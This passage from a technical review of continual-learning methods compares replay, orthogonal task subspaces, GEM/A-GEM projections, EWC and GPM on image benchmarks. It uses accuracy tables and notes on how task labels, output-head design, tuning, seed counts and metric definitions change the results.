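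$$P_t = O_tO_t^{\top},$$

where the columns of $O_t$ are perpendicular unit vectors reserved for task $t$. Because no two tasks share a direction, their gradients are perpendicular at that layer. They need not stay perpendicular in the layers below, so the method also keeps each weight matrix orthonormal ($W^{\top}W = I$), which preserves angles as the gradients pass back through it.

The experiments used twenty tasks and one pass through the data. The model had access to the task identity, and the replay versions stored one image per class.

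| Accuracy (%) | Split CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 42.6 | 36.1 |
| EWC | 43.2 | 34.8 |
| Separate subspaces | 50.3 | 40.1 |
| Replay | 59.6 | 49.8 |
| Replay and separate subspaces | 61.2 | 49.5 |
| Replay, separate subspaces and orthonormal weights | 64.3 | 51.4 |
| Joint training | 71.0 | 65.1 |

Chaudhry and colleagues found that storing one image per class helped more than giving tasks separate subspaces. Adding the subspaces to replay gained 1.6 points on CIFAR-100, which is within the variation between seeds, and nothing on miniImageNet. Orthonormal weights helped more, but they did not test these weights with replay alone, so the weights might help even without separating tasks. The complete method's lead over replay shrank as the buffer grew, which they explain by saying that a network with a large memory can relearn what it forgets.

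In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess and colleagues had another reason to combine the two. They found that when a network starts training on a new task, its accuracy on an old one drops sharply, even if it keeps training on all the old data, though much of the loss is temporary. Better replay cannot remove this "stability gap", so they tried changing the path that training takes.

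A preregistered study added the projection from GEM or A-GEM to replay of 100 stored images per class. GEM works like A-GEM but checks each update against a separate gradient for each old task instead of one average gradient.

| Final accuracy (%), five seeds | Replay | Replay with A-GEM | Replay with GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST, domain-incremental | 91.9 | 91.8 | 93.7 |
| CIFAR-100, domain-incremental | 48.6 | 48.6 | 23.9 |
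| Split CIFAR-100, class-incremental | 22.8 | 22.4 | 7.1 |
| Split miniImageNet, class-incremental | 16.9 | 16.9 | 4.7 |

GEM's projection helped only on rotated digits and badly damaged learning on photographs. A-GEM's made almost no difference, and a little algebra suggests why. On task $t$, replay already follows the mixed gradient

$$g = \tfrac{1}{t}\,g_{\text{new}} + \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{t}\right)g_{\text{old}}.$$

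A-GEM changes this only if $g^{\top}g_{\text{old}}$ is negative, which requires

$$g_{\text{new}}^{\top}g_{\text{old}} < -(t-1)\,\|g_{\text{old}}\|^2.$$

By the tenth task, the projection acts only if the part of the new gradient that opposes the old one is more than nine times as long as the old gradient. Replay alone has therefore usually resolved the conflict.

These results show that reducing conflict between gradients is not enough to improve on replay. They don't rule out a benefit from combining replay with GPM, because the projections tested depend on the gradients of stored examples, while GPM protects the inputs to each layer. On the text stream described earlier, a small amount of replay also beat every ordinary projection method.

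### Details that change the result

Some comparisons give one method information that the others lack. On twenty permuted MNIST tasks, Chaudhry and colleagues' subspace method scored 86.6% without storing any images, while replay scored 79.5%. But their method uses the task label at test time to select that task's matrix, $P_t$. The other methods apparently did not receive the task label on MNIST, because the paper mentions using it to choose an output head only on CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet. Replay also stored only one image per class for each task.

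The point in training when output units are added can matter even more. Hsu and colleagues tested two setups on class-incremental permuted MNIST, where the network must identify both the digit and the pixel shuffle. One setup added units for new classes with each task, while the other had all 100 units from the start.

| Class-incremental permuted MNIST (%) | Units appear with each task | All units present from the start |
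|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with Adam | 14.0 | 42.3 |
| Fine-tuning with Adagrad | 29.1 | 79.5 |
| EWC | 26.3 | 92.0 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 58.5 | 79.4 |
| Replay, 4,000 images | 96.3 | 96.2 |

EWC went from near failure to within five points of replay. This fits the earlier point that a penalty can preserve the low scores a network has learned to give unused classes. On Split MNIST, however, the same change left EWC at 19.8%. Whether EWC works in class-incremental learning therefore depends on the benchmark and the design of the head.

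Tuning can also reverse a result. Several earlier papers had reported poor scores for EWC on task-incremental Split MNIST, but van de Ven and Tolias got it to work by using penalties several orders of magnitude stronger than usual. Telling two digits apart is easy, so the gradients after training are tiny, and so is the Fisher information that EWC uses to weight its penalty.

Researchers can often find suitable hyperparameters only by running the whole task sequence repeatedly, which a deployed system could not do. GPM's energy threshold started at 97% on Split CIFAR-100 and rose by 0.3 points with each task, while on miniImageNet it started at 98.5% and rose by 0.03 points. The method does not determine these schedules in advance. Chaudhry and colleagues used a fairer procedure, tuning every method on the first three tasks and excluding those tasks from the final score.

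Short task sequences hide how much accuracy online EWC loses over many tasks and how much it depends on penalty strength. Hsu and colleagues built a task-incremental sequence of 78 two-class tasks from five image datasets. In a convolutional network, online EWC with the best penalty strength averaged 95.5% after 11 tasks and 79.6% after all 78. With the worst penalty strength, it finished at 54.6%, which is close to guessing and below the 60.7% from fine-tuning with Adam. Fine-tuning with Adagrad finished at 73.5% without a search for the best settings. The later tasks may have been harder, so some of the decline may not be forgetting.

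The number of seeds matters most when results vary widely. In LibContinual's shuffled test, GPM scored 62.5% and InfLoRA 57.1%, with standard deviations of 4.6 and 9.3 points. If each average comes from five seeds, the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points, so the 5.4-point gap is weak evidence that GPM is better.

"Average accuracy" can mean ACC, but Li and colleagues use it for the mean of the scores after each stage, which includes the early stages when there is little to forget. On single-pass CIFAR-10, EWC scored 35.9% by that measure and 10.0% after the final stage.
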